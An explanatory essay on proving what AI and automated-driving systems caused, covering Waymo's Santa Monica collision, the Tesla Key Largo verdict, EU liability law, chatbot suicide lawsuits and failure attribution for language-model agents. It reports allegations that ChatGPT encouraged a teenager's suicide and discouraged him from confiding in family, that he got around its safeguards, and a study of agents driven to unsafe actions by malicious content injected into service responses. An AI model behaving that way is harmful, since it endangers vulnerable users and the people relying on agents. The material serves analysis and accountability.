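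Waymo's claim is about severity, since the girl is hit in both the actual collision and the modelled one. The difference would still matter to her, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). The agency later asked Waymo for video starting 30 seconds before contact and for every simulation and analysis of the incident. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space under each question is blank. NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded the evaluation, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. A separate recall query, which NHTSA opened in November, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and concerns school buses, as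 Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

### How the model driver reacts

A reference driver model is a mathematical model of how a specified human driver would have responded in a given conflict. Waymo calls its model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) defines this driver as someone looking through the windscreen at the road ahead who is neither sleepy nor intoxicated. Waymo accepts that no real person drives like this all the time.

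Simpler models give the driver a fixed reaction time, often taken from experiments in which people respond to a sound or a brake light. Real conflicts rarely have such a clear starting signal. Waymo found that these models predict that drivers respond later than they actually do when danger appears suddenly, and earlier than they do when it builds up slowly.

Waymo's alternative comes from work by Engström and colleagues, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises. The alternative treats a driver's reaction as a change of belief. For example, a driver might at first expect the car ahead to keep moving. If that car brakes hard, the driver acts once enough evidence of the braking has built up.

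Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), explain how Waymo quantified this idea. For each type of conflict, its researchers wrote down the driver's initial expectation and the surprising alternative. Annotators then marked when the surprising evidence began and ended in recordings of real driving. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts response time from the interval between those two moments. For a new conflict, someone marks the same two moments, and the model returns a single response time.

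The simulated driver then brakes, with deceleration rising at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.28 seconds. Waymo took both the rate and the maximum from human crashes and near-crashes. It also simulates braking while swerving to each side, and discards any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object beside it.

"Fully attentive" therefore describes where the driver is looking, not how wary the driver is. The response depends on what the driver expected, so a driver who expects children to run out between stopped cars should react sooner than one who expects an empty lane. Waymo has not published what it assumed the driver expected in Santa Monica, or which moment it used as the start of the surprise.

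### The Chandler reconstructions

The main published test of the method used fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran a driverless taxi service. Scanlon and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017. They obtained records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or for what. After excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads, they had 72 crashes with 91 positions in which Waymo's software could replace a driver.

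In 52 of these positions, the original driver had made the surprising move that led to the crash, such as running a red light. The simulated Waymo avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by not making the same move. In the other 39, the original driver had to respond to someone else, and the simulated Waymo avoided 32 of those crashes. In three of the remaining seven, another vehicle hit it from behind, which no response could have prevented.

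A 2021 Waymo study had already reported those results. The 2022 study added the model driver, but only for the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo needed to brake or steer urgently.

| In the 16 urgent conflicts | Waymo | Model human |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts avoided | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
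| Intersection conflicts avoided | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Waymo's software avoided only two more collisions than the model driver. In all six crashes that the model driver failed to avoid, another vehicle was turning left across its path, and in three of them the model driver had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute Waymo's advantage mainly to earlier responses. Waymo's software and the model driver both avoided every collision with a pedestrian, so the Chandler results provide no evidence that the software outperforms an attentive human when someone steps into the road.

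They also do not show that the model predicts human behaviour accurately. That would require comparing its predicted responses with those of attentive people in conflicts not used to fit it. The Chandler simulations could not provide this check because police reported that many of the original drivers were impaired, and because the simulations replaced how each driver had approached the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues suggest putting the model in the original driver's position as future work. Waymo (2022) has since described using NIEON to help decide when its cars were ready to drive without a human in Chandler, Phoenix and San Francisco, and to assess new software releases. The company's reliance on the model is not evidence that the model is accurate.

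### What a quarter of a second is worth

Waymo has not published the response time behind its 14 mph figure, but its published speeds are enough to estimate how much later the modelled human braked. A car that slows from speed v₁ to v₂ at constant deceleration a covers (v₁² − v₂²)/2a. If a is 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The Waymo must therefore have started braking 2 metres before the point where the modelled human did. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, that is a delay of about 0.26 seconds.

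This assumes that both cars brake equally well. If deceleration builds up gradually in both, as it does in NIEON, the result hardly changes. But if the Waymo reached full braking instantly and only the human's braking built up gradually, the difference in response time would shrink to about 0.13 seconds, and the Waymo's faster braking would account for the rest.

The next table shows how much the impact speed depends on that delay, assuming constant braking at 8 m/s² in both cars.

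| How much later than the Waymo the human brakes | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 6 mph |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | 13 mph |
| 0.26 seconds (Waymo's claim) | 14 mph |
| 0.3 seconds | 15 mph |
| 0.4 seconds | 17 mph |

An attentive driver who responded a tenth of a second sooner than Waymo's model, NIEON, would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who responded a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. Attentive drivers' response times almost certainly vary by more than that. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON uses only one response time and suggest that other versions could vary it. A range of impact speeds would have described Waymo's result better than a single figure.

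The claim that a human driver would have done worse is more secure than the estimate of how much worse. To do as well as the Waymo from the same speed and position, a person would have had to start braking as early as the car did, which is unlikely when a child runs out from behind an SUV.

The car itself came very close to avoiding contact. A full stop from 17 mph takes 3.6 metres at this rate of braking, 0.45 metres more than the car had. It would have stopped in time if it had braked about 0.06 seconds sooner.

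### The same child and a slower car

Suppose the driver, human or automated, approaches the gap between the stopped cars at 12 mph. Braking and response times stay the same, and the girl crosses at the same place and speed without reacting to the car. The calculation also needs a rule for when she appears, because a slower car would not have been in the same place at that moment. She could appear when the car is the same distance from her path as the real car was, or when it is the same number of seconds away at its current speed.

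The table gives both versions, along with results for 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left. Where the distance stays the same, the figures for the human driver also depend on response time, which is assumed to be between half a second and one second.

| Approach speed | Held the same when she appears | Waymo | Model human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Actual approach | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
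| 15 mph | Distance | Stops | Hits at 8 to 10 mph |
| 15 mph | Time | Hits at about 1 mph | Hits at 12 mph |
| 12 mph | Distance | Stops | Stops |
| 12 mph | Time | Stops | Hits at 9 mph |

At 12 mph, the Waymo avoids the collision under either rule. The modelled human avoids it only if the distance stays the same, which seems the more natural assumption when the hazard is a fixed gap beside a parked or queuing SUV. Under the other rule, slowing to 12 mph still helps the human about as much as starting to brake a fifth of a second sooner at 17 mph, but slightly less than responding when the Waymo did.

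Because the girl was moving, small delays in the car's arrival matter more than the table suggests. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. If she was running at 3 metres per second, she probably needed only another tenth or two of a second to get clear. In the 15-mph case with the same time, the Waymo reaches her path about 0.15 seconds later than the real car did, so the 1-mph contact might well become a near miss. The modelled human driver at 17 mph would still have hit her, because a car that braked later would have reached her path about 0.18 seconds sooner, when she was roughly half a metre further back and still in front of it.

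These figures also depend on the assumption that Waymo's software would have detected her just as quickly from a slower car. The company could check this in a closed-loop simulation, but not by arithmetic.

The car may have broken the 15-mph limit before it left the zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that it probably did, because it was travelling at 17 mph so soon after the zone ended. But it had recently turned out of a side street and may still have been speeding up. With a gentle acceleration of around 1 m/s², it could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph before braking. Waymo's speed log would show whether the car broke the limit, and NHTSA expects to examine whether the system keeps to posted limits.

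### Where the comparison should begin

Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears, with NIEON at the same speed and position as the Waymo. Everything the car did earlier is therefore the same for both drivers. The advantage is that any difference in the outcome must come from how each driver responded, and an investigator does not have to decide how a human would have driven down the street.

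The 14 mph estimate may also be too favourable to human drivers. Before braking, the car was travelling 8 mph below the posted limit of 25 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. On the assumptions used above, an attentive person driving at the limit would probably have hit her at 22 to 25 mph. If the alternative to a Waymo is an ordinary driver in a hurry, the 14 mph estimate could understate the Waymo's benefit.

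Critics want the comparison to start earlier. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or by taking another route. NHTSA's opening notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, all of which might have prompted such a driver to slow down. The NTSB describes the SUV as queued at a stop sign rather than double-parked, but a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time is still a reason for caution.

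Waymo's own research supports the critics' view that the earlier period matters. In the Chandler simulations, 36 of the crashes in which the Waymo had to respond to someone else were avoidable. Early, non-urgent actions such as slowing down prevented 20 of them, and emergency braking or steering prevented another 12. Scanlon and colleagues write that NIEON does not represent how drivers manage blocked views, and that readers should treat the comparison only as an evaluation of the response once a conflict has emerged. Waymo's blog post about Santa Monica omits that restriction.

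One fatal crash in Chandler shows a problem with giving the model driver the same approach speed as the Waymo. The original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. The simulated Waymo approached at the limit, so the model driver did too, and it failed to slow below the original driver's impact speed. The model driver is meant to represent an ideal human, but its risk of serious injury was slightly higher than the original driver's.

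Starting earlier creates a different problem, because many changes unrelated to careful driving would also have prevented the collision. If the car had waited five more seconds after dropping off its passenger, it would have missed the girl. Koopman's alternative route would also have avoided her, but taking it counts as careful driving only if the reason is that the street is dangerous at that hour. Both changes pass the but-for test because they keep the car and the child from meeting. To find out whether caution would have helped, an investigator should keep the encounter and change how the driver approaches it, as the calculations at 12 and 15 mph do.

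By those calculations, both sides could be right. The Waymo probably hit the girl more slowly than an attentive human would have from the same speed and position. A human with ordinary reactions who had slowed to 12 mph might not have hit her at all. The second result matters more for deciding whether the collision was preventable, and Waymo's 14 mph figure is irrelevant to it.

However, Koopman does not say how slowly his careful driver would have gone, and 12 mph is less than half the posted limit. A defensible figure could come from measuring how fast people drive along 24th Street during drop-off and how much the more cautious ones slow down beside a queue. Scanlon and colleagues recognise the gap and suggest a second reference model for the period before a conflict.

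Better records would also narrow the dispute. The Robot Report noted soon after the collision that the 14 mph was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the company should publish it, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If she was visible getting out of her car, or through the windows of the car in front, the conflict began before the point where Waymo's comparison starts. The 30 seconds of video that NHTSA requested should be enough to check this. An investigator would still have to decide how much a careful driver should have inferred from a brief glimpse of a child beside a stopped car.

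## The Tesla crash in Key Largo: recovered data and proof of causation in court

The investigators in Tempe and Santa Monica could stop at concluding that a different design might have helped, but a civil jury has to decide whether a defect caused the harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury found in August 2025 that a defect in a Tesla Model S was a legal cause of a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, even though the driver had been reaching for his phone when he ran a stop sign. Tesla has appealed.

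### The crash and the verdict

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends in a T-junction. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, which steers the car and controls its speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Autopilot kept to 45 mph on roads of this kind, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

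McGee told police that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs, but that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. He settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial.

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a July brief in which business groups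 oppose any duty to adopt non-standard car features. In another brief, the Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

The 33 percent is a share of fault, not the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the crash would not have happened without the defect. A juror could be almost certain that a better design would have saved Benavides Leon and still think that McGee deserved most of the blame.

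### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla saves a "collision snapshot", which contains camera video and data on what the software had detected. The police investigator asked Tesla for help retrieving it from the Autopilot computer. According to *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026), the company instead sent a single forward-facing video and data from the central screen, including a record of a 13-minute call to an airline that ended two seconds after the crash. Tesla said it did not have the rest.

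The snapshot had reached Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded it automatically, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server's copy as well. He thought this had most likely happened during a bulk deletion, not because anyone had singled out this crash.

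The remaining copy was in the car. About two months after the crash, the investigator took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. Switching the computer on could have destroyed the snapshot, because the computer then runs automatic processes that may overwrite stored files. The technician swore that he had never switched it on, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

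In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computer from the police and sought help from a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to examine it. Greentheonly objected, and both sides eventually agreed that he could extract the data while a forensic specialist checked each step. Working from a copy, he found the snapshot among files marked for deletion, along with the record of Tesla's confirmation. He then made a video of the crash that showed what the software had detected in each frame. Greentheonly did not testify, but Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, relied on the video and the car's other logs.

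The recovered data established that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. The car had not braked or sounded an alarm for any of them. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the data was "amazingly helpful" because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer used the same few seconds of data to draw attention to the missing warning, and both lawyers could have been right.

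The dispute also gave the plaintiffs an argument that had little to do with causation. Judge Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' cost of recovering it. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) complains that she still let the plaintiffs argue that its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". A jury that suspects a cover-up may be less willing to give the company the benefit of the doubt about what another design would have done.

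### From what the car detected to what it could have done

The recovered video shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet (35 metres). At 62 mph, those distances left 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. These figures allow a rough test of the claim that the car should have acted on what it detected. The table assumes steady braking at 8 m/s² and, where the car only warns, that the driver brakes one second after the warning. It also shows the result at 45 mph, the speed Autopilot would have held if McGee had not pressed the accelerator.

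| Response to the detection | At 62 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes at 170 feet | Stops about 4 metres short | Stops |
| Car warns driver at 170 feet | Hits at 44 mph | Stops |
| Car brakes at 116 feet | Hits at 32 mph | Stops |
| Car warns driver at 116 feet | Hits at 57 mph | Hits at 28 mph |

At McGee's speed, only immediate full braking for the Tahoe would have prevented the collision, and a delay of 0.14 seconds would have left no margin. A warning would have come too late to prevent it, especially as McGee was reaching towards the floor, though it might have reduced the force of the impact. An earlier trigger would change these results considerably. According to Tesla's manual, the collision warning system monitors up to 525 feet ahead, which is nearly six seconds at 62 mph, and McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet.

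Tesla also objects that the detections came from software in "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. The car's working emergency system responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, while the Tahoe stood side-on beyond the end of the road. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake more often for things that are not in its way, which can cause other crashes. Tesla says the plaintiffs' experts did not dispute this.

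One crash can't show how common those false alarms would have been. Because the detector is a learned model, their frequency would have to be measured by running it on many ordinary drives. Shadow mode, in effect a live version of open-loop replay, is well suited to this. Tesla was therefore in a much better position than the plaintiffs to measure how often their proposed design would have raised false alarms.

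Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. He thought they probably failed to engage because of the Tahoe's angle, the poor light, the car's speed and a lack of information about lanes and free space. He argued that a safe car would have had an automatic braking system that could handle these conditions.

### Two designs that depended on the driver

The plaintiffs' other two proposals would have changed what McGee did, so the evidence for them concerned his habits more than the car's software. The first was to limit Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere. The car could already identify the type of road by GPS and lower its speed accordingly. Moore said that at least two other manufacturers restricted their systems in this way by 2019.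 Tesla says that only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance, the Cadillac CT6, had such a restriction, and that Cadillac needed it because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

The number of manufacturers that restricted where drivers could use their systems is relevant to whether Tesla's design was reasonable, but not to whether a restriction would have prevented the crash. A restriction would certainly have kept Autopilot off on Card Sound Road, but it is uncertain how McGee would have driven without Autopilot.

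The second proposal was a stricter penalty for inattention. The car measured force on the steering wheel to check that the driver was holding it. After repeated warnings, it gave a "strikeout" that disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver put the car in park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the night of the crash, and restarted Autopilot an average of two and a half minutes after each one. Moore argued that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash.

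Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Judge Bloom called this persuasive but left it to the jury. The objection seems weaker than she suggested. McGee made the trip two or three times a week and averaged about one strikeout per trip. If his habits had stayed the same, either an earlier lockout would still have been in effect that night, or he would have started the trip with Autopilot and lost it after the strikeout he actually received.

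Moore also argued that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted that the two arguments were compatible, because McGee would either have behaved better or lost the system. But the monitor checked his hands, and Tesla says it detected them on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds before the crash. A driver anxious to avoid a strikeout could have held the wheel with one hand and felt for his phone with the other, which is apparently what McGee did. A camera tracking his eyes would have been a better remedy, though according to Tesla only four cars had one at the time.

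Both proposals therefore rest on the claim that McGee would have paid more attention if he had been steering himself. There is good reason to believe this, because the car was still steering while he pressed the accelerator, and a driver who looks away for long without that help will leave his lane. But Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. Missy Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert and one of Waymo's critics after the Santa Monica collision, accepted that it would be speculative to say he would have stayed off his phone without Autopilot.

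Later events are only weak evidence of whether stronger safeguards would have prevented the crash. Tesla has since adopted a one-week suspension, which Judge Bloom took as a sign that the company expected it to affect drivers. Cummings testified that the changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash. NHTSA counted 20 crashes after that recall, but these show only that the new safeguards sometimes fail and don't establish that they would have failed with McGee.

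### Tesla's case against the driver

Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause. He was speeding in the dark, he knew the stop sign was there because he had stopped at it dozens of times, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. The company also tested the top-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and reported that none could have avoided the collision.

McGee's admission proves that his inattention was a but-for cause of the crash, but Autopilot's design may have been one too, because a crash can need both. The tests are better evidence that the design made no difference, but only for automatic braking. They reproduced McGee's driving with other cars, so they could not show whether a road restriction or a lockout would have prevented the crash by changing how he drove. They also compared the Model S only with cars that were on sale in 2019. A design that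 nobody had yet sold might still have prevented the crash, although Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made.

The jury found that the car had a defect that was a legal cause of the harm, but it didn't identify the defect, so the verdict doesn't show which argument succeeded. Jurors may have compared the car with different hypothetical safer cars. Tesla uses this uncertainty to argue for a new trial, saying that the verdict can't stand if the evidence for any one of the theories put to the jury was too weak.

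### What the plaintiffs had to prove

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. Tesla cites a 1984 Florida decision under which a judge must rule for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced". Before trial, however, Judge Bloom had to decide whether the experts' methods were reliable enough for a jury to hear their opinions, and she repeated that this does not require certainty. She admitted Moore's opinion about the lockout without deciding whether he was right.

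She did exclude Moore's opinion that Tesla should have trained its customers better. He had not said what the training should have covered or how it would have made the crash less likely, so the jury had no counterfactual claim to assess.

*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Bloom let the case proceed because there was enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a substantial factor in the injuries. Florida's standard jury instruction for product cases combines this test with but-for causation, although "substantial factor" can sound like a lower standard. Under the instruction, a defect is a legal cause if it contributes substantially to the injury, so that one can reasonably say the injury would not have occurred but for the defect. The defect need not be the only cause, so McGee's recklessness did not automatically clear Tesla.

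A separate rule governs whether a design is defective. Many states require plaintiffs to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt this requirement. Plaintiffs there can instead show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The judge therefore held that Moore did not have to name another car that would have stopped.

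This makes a defect easier to prove and can make causation almost automatic. If the benchmark is a car that warns or brakes in time, as consumers supposedly expect, that car would by definition have avoided the crash. Nobody has to explain how it would have recognised the Tahoe or how many false alarms it would have produced. Requiring the plaintiffs to specify an alternative design would have brought those questions before the jury.

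Tesla has done better where the disputed part was purely physical. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2025) decided one such case a few months before the Miami trial. James Riley argued that a Tesla's battery cells had walls too thin to prevent a fire after a crash and that the battery pack lacked fire-retardant material. The trial judge excluded his expert's opinion on the walls and ruled for Tesla on that claim. The claim about fire-retardant material failed for lack of evidence on causation, according to Casemine. An engineer could in principle have built the alternative battery and tested it. Nobody could run such a test on McGee's behavior, and the court in Miami was willing to rely on professional experience instead.

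### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, changes who bears the risk when proof is missing. It covers software, including AI systems, and member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps them prove each of these.

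Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter for data stored in a format that only the manufacturer can read.

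Article 10 then tells courts when to presume what the claimant can't prove.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
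| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, particularly for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a European court heard a case like the one in Key Largo and the manufacturer failed to hand over the snapshot, the court would presume that the car was defective. The claimants would still need a causal link, but they could argue that hitting an obstacle while the driver looks away is typical of a system with weak driver monitoring. The manufacturer would then have to show that McGee would have crashed anyway, and Moore's concession that this was possible would probably not be enough. This procedure changes who loses if nobody can establish what McGee would have done, but it doesn't make that easier to find out.

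In Florida, McGee's share of the blame reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds. Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that third party.

American law has its own presumptions. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded, preserving a presumption of product defect. Such a presumption would not have resolved the dispute about McGee, which was largely about causation.

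### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

Disclosure helps only if the evidence still exists. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they operated and identify risks. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for the plaintiffs in Miami, who recovered the snapshot more than five years after the crash.

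The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health that a system causes directly or indirectly. A provider must normally report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. For a death, suspicion of a causal link is enough, and the limit is ten days. These thresholds are much lower than the standard for liability because authorities need to hear about an incident before anyone knows what caused it. The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For a learned model, that rule could be as important as the logs, because investigators can't rerun the system that failed if the provider has already replaced it.

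The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements to no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. These requirements largely do not apply to cars, which the Act leaves to separate vehicle legislation. That legislation requires new cars to have event data recorders, but these store a few seconds of data such as speed and braking, not what the software detected.

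### When a person's own decision comes between

The problem of McGee's behaviour is harder in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations were allowed to continue. As in the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs say that the system detected the danger and did not act on it.

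In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. The first is a but-for argument that he might have died anyway. The last resembles Tesla's argument about McGee's misuse of Autopilot. American courts have also often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the legal chain of causation, with exceptions that vary by state. A plaintiff may therefore have to overcome that rule even after proving that the death would not have happened without the chatbot.

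Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. An earlier case in Florida concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what caused his death.

The transcript gives these cases one advantage over Key Largo because it preserves both sides of the conversation. OpenAI could return the model to an earlier message, add a stronger safeguard and measure how often its reply changes. But once the reply changes, Adam's later messages, like the later frames of the Tempe recording, are no longer valid evidence of what would have happened next. Studies of other people in crisis could show only whether a safeguard lowers the risk on average, and a simulation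 of Adam would rely on an assumption about what he would have done.

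## Failed runs of language-model agents: replaying them to find the decisive step

When a language-model agent fails at a task on a computer, researchers can come much closer to repeating the run than anyone could to repeating George McGee's drive in a different car. They restore the files, tools and messages the agent was working with, return it to the middle of the run and see whether it fails again. They usually want to find the step that caused the failure, so that a developer knows what to fix. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its inputs, reasoning, actions and results in one run, and the transcript is the written record of it.

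### Naming the step

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, made finding the decisive step a standard research task. It contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, and a method has to name the agent and the step that caused each failure. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind this definition. An investigator keeps everything before the step as it was, replaces the agent's action with a correct one that it could have taken, and runs the system forward. If the run now succeeds, the step was a decisive error.

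This definition applies the but-for test to one step at a time, but people and models usually apply it by reading the transcript. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, describe a run in which a user asked how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on figures from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find the price of a bottle there. Another agent, meant to check the work, then used a price it had assumed, and the group gave a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues treat the assumed price as the decisive step. But if a better search would have found the real price, the search was the decisive step under the definition, because it came earlier. Finding out whether it would have requires rerunning the task with a better search.

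When the benchmark appeared, the best method identified the right step in only about 14 percent of runs. Newer models do much better, although the scores still vary widely.

| Runs | Method | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated by algorithm (9 steps on average) | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52% |
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | ReCast, trained for the task | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted (29 steps on average) | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 39% |
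| Who&When, hand-crafted | ReCast, trained for the task | 33% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | Random guess | 26% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | GPT-5.6 Luna, shown one step at a time | 64% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | ReCast, trained for the task | 91% |

The scores for Terra and Opus come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The rest come from Jin and colleagues, who used a different selection of runs. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the hand-crafted runs are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably tested only 28 of those runs, and one run could shift a score by almost four percentage points. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 percent of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 36 percent.

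*Who&When Pro* (2026) describes a larger successor whose labels come from deliberately injected errors rather than from anyone's reading of the runs. The researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, then injected an error there that led to failure. They built 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 existing benchmarks. According to *CatchBench* (2026), a related benchmark, each label identifies the responsible agent, the step and the type of failure. These labels are more reliable than a reader's because the original run succeeded without the error. A few runs may still have failed for another reason, since the agent made new random choices after the injection.

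Jin and colleagues got the 91 percent after training their system on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may have scored well by learning to recognise injected errors. When they trained it on separate data and tested it on the original Who&When runs, it found the right step less than half the time.

### Why reading the transcript is not enough

A transcript shows which events came before a failure, but not which of them made a difference. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) studied 24,000 runs from a safety benchmark in which attackers tried to get agents to do something unsafe. In the cases they could classify, 85 percent of the unsafe actions followed malicious content in a response from an online service, rather than in local files, memory or tool descriptions. But 85 percent of those test cases used that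 route, so the figure does not show that service responses are the most dangerous route. After adjusting for the type of attack and the type of behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether service responses were more or less dangerous than the other routes.

Readers also tend to choose steps that come too late. Xia and colleagues found that models often wrongly blamed agents that check or retrieve information, and suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible in these agents' work. These agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so models were sometimes right to blame them.

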